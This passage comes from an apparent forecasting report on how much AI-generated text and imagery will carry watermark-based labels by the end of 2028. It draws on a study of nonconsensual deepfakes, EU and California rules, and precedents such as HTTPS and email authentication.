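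These figures describe only new text. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that about one in four crawlable web pages contained AI-generated text in August 2026, and that the share was growing faster each year. Most of that text predates the watermarks, and PPC Land's *Claude text gains invisible watermarks across 5 Anthropic products* notes that the EU does not require companies to mark text generated before 2 August 2026. The proportion of all AI text online that has a watermark will therefore lag behind the proportion of new AI text that does.

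### Images made to deceive

The best recent evidence about which tools deceivers choose comes from a different kind of abuse. For *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) collected 24,105 nonconsensual AI-generated sexual images and videos of real people from one board of the anonymous forum 4chan. They used a commercial classifier to guess which model had made each item.

Two families of downloadable models, Stable Diffusion and Flux, accounted for about 58% of the fully generated images, and two other downloadable models, Wan and Hunyuan, accounted for about 74% of the videos. The remaining 42% or so of images and 26% or so of videos came from all other tools, including some that add marks and some that don't. The classifier may have misattributed some items, and people who commit fraud or spread political fakes may prefer other tools.

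On this evidence, we estimate that 30% of deceptive images come from tools that mark their output. We assume that 40% of those images keep their marks, since some deceivers remove them, and that the 60% labeling rate measured in the upload test applies to the images that keep them. Only about 7% of deceptive images would then reach readers with an automatic label.

Different inputs matter most for fraud. The share would rise only to 12% if platforms labeled every marked image they received. It would rise to 18% if no deceiver removed a mark, and to 24% if every deceiver used a tool that adds marks. A campaign to improve platform labeling could therefore succeed for ordinary AI images but barely affect fraud.

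The EU has begun to regulate some of these tools directly. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) reports that since 2 December the EU has banned AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, more than twice the maximum for failing to mark output. A ban on a tool does not depend on a mark surviving, but it is hard to enforce against software that people already have on their own computers.

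### How reliable are historical analogies?

Forecasting from similar cases is more accurate than unaided judgment, but not by enough to justify much confidence. In *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2007) tested a method in which experts list similar past situations, rate how similar they are and say what outcome each one suggests. An administrator then turns the answers into a forecast. For decisions in eight conflicts, experts without the method were right 32% of the time, little better than chance, while forecasts made with it were right 46% of the time.

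The rate rose to 60% among experts who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one. These experts were predicting what people would decide in a dispute, so the percentages don't apply to the adoption of technical standards. The results do suggest using several precedents and giving more weight to the ones we know in detail.

Eighteen schemes is also a small sample. Seven yes-or-no checks can combine in 128 ways, so most combinations have no example. All six schemes with an active gatekeeper became common, but even if they were a random sample, the true success rate could plausibly be as low as 54%. Someone could argue that browser makers acted as gatekeepers for P3P and company names, since they rewarded sites that had them. Counting those two, the record would be six out of eight, and the true rate could be as low as 35%.

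The schemes are not a random sample either. People remember HTTPS because it succeeded and SDMI because it failed in public, and they forget standards that a few companies used for some years without much notice.

The checks also overlap. Every scheme with an active gatekeeper also offered early adopters some benefit, often one the gatekeeper had created, so we cannot tell how well either would work alone. All six schemes with easily faked or removed marks failed, but none of them had a gatekeeper that fully acted, so forgery may have contributed little to their failure.

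A more serious problem is that the table was filled in with hindsight. In 2014, a year before free certificates became available, an observer would have put "no" under early benefit for most small websites. In 2022, the same observer would have put "no" under gatekeeper for email authentication, but Google announced its new rules the next year. The table is therefore more useful for explaining what happens once a gatekeeper acts than for predicting whether one will.

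### Where AI differs from the precedents

Some differences favour AI marks. HTTPS needed the cooperation of millions of website owners, while an AI company can mark everything it generates with one change to its software. A few companies also produce much of the AI content. Google's *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* reported over 20 billion items with the company's watermark, and Tarre later reported more than 100 billion images and videos. Nobody publishes the total number of AI images, so we can't calculate Google's share from these counts.

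Platforms can also change faster than phone networks did, because they don't have to replace old equipment. Some already have their own reasons to identify AI content. Axios reports that Snap has stopped promoting AI-generated video in its main feed and that LinkedIn is testing a button for reporting "AI slop". If users keep complaining about such content, platforms will want reliable ways to find it.

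However, that may not lead platforms to adopt marks. The newsletter platform Substack chose Pangram's detection software, which doesn't need a watermark. Platforms also have a reason to avoid conspicuous labels, which can reduce engagement.

Other differences make marking AI content harder than the precedents. A website owner has no reason to hide a valid certificate, but many people would rather not have an AI mark on their work. Rewriting text with AI is also far easier than forging a phone call's signature.

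Downloadable models have no close parallel among the successful schemes. Cui and colleagues examined an archive of models for making sexual images and found that the original hosts had deleted 63% of the models at least once, yet all were still available. California's coming duty on download sites will therefore do little about models that are already in circulation.

### An estimate for the end of 2028

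The precedents suggest roughly how fast labeling could grow. The share of calls that arrived signed rose by 9 percentage points between August 2021 and December 2023, the first 28 months of the US mandate. DMARC adoption rose by 23 points between 2023 and early 2026, after Google and Yahoo threatened to reject mail. Adding these gains to the current 34% gives a range of 43% to 57% after a similar period.

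The chain calculation leads to a similar figure. New laws could raise the share of AI images made with marking tools to 90%, wider use of watermarks could raise the survival rate of marks to 75%, and platforms could label 75% of the marked images they receive. Multiplying these three assumed values gives 51%. About half of AI images on the largest platforms will probably carry a label by the end of 2028, with a plausible range of 35% to 65%. The share of AI text that reaches readers with a watermark-based warning will probably stay below 5%, and the labeled share of deceptive images below 15%.

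Researchers could check each part of the image estimate by repeating existing tests. The table shows how the 51% would change if one result differed from the forecast and the others matched it.

| Test to repeat | Result that would raise the estimate | Result that would lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Upload marked AI images to the largest platforms | 85% labeled: 57% | 60% labeled: about 40% |
| Collect AI images in circulation and look for readable marks | 90% survival: 61% | 60% survival: about 40% |
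| Count which generators add marks, weighted by use | 95% of images: 53% | 75% of images: 42% |

The upload test will be most informative in the second half of 2027. California's duty on large platforms begins on 1 January 2027, and Bloomberg Law's *AI Slop Drives States to Act as Federal Rules Lag* reports that a Washington law with the same provenance requirements takes effect on 1 February. If labeling rates have barely changed six months later, the laws are probably not working. A penalty against a platform would be a good sign for the forecast. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) notes that private citizens cannot sue under the California law, so enforcement depends on public officials.

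For text, the most important thing to watch is who can check it for watermarks. The EU code's requirement that detectors work together applies from 2 February 2027, according to PPC Land. If a search engine, a word processor or widely used school software began reading several companies' watermarks and showing the results, the 5% ceiling would be too low. Coverage would rise if OpenAI decided to watermark text worldwide, and fall if Anthropic decided to limit its watermark to Europe.

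The forecast for deceptive images needs a count that nobody yet publishes. For every fake they confirm, fact-checkers could record whether the earliest copy they can find has a readable mark. The calculation above implies that about 12% would have one (0.3 × 0.4). If 60 of 200 confirmed fakes had marks, deceivers would be much more careless than assumed, and platform labeling would be far more useful against them. If only five had marks, even perfect labeling would expose almost none of the fakes.
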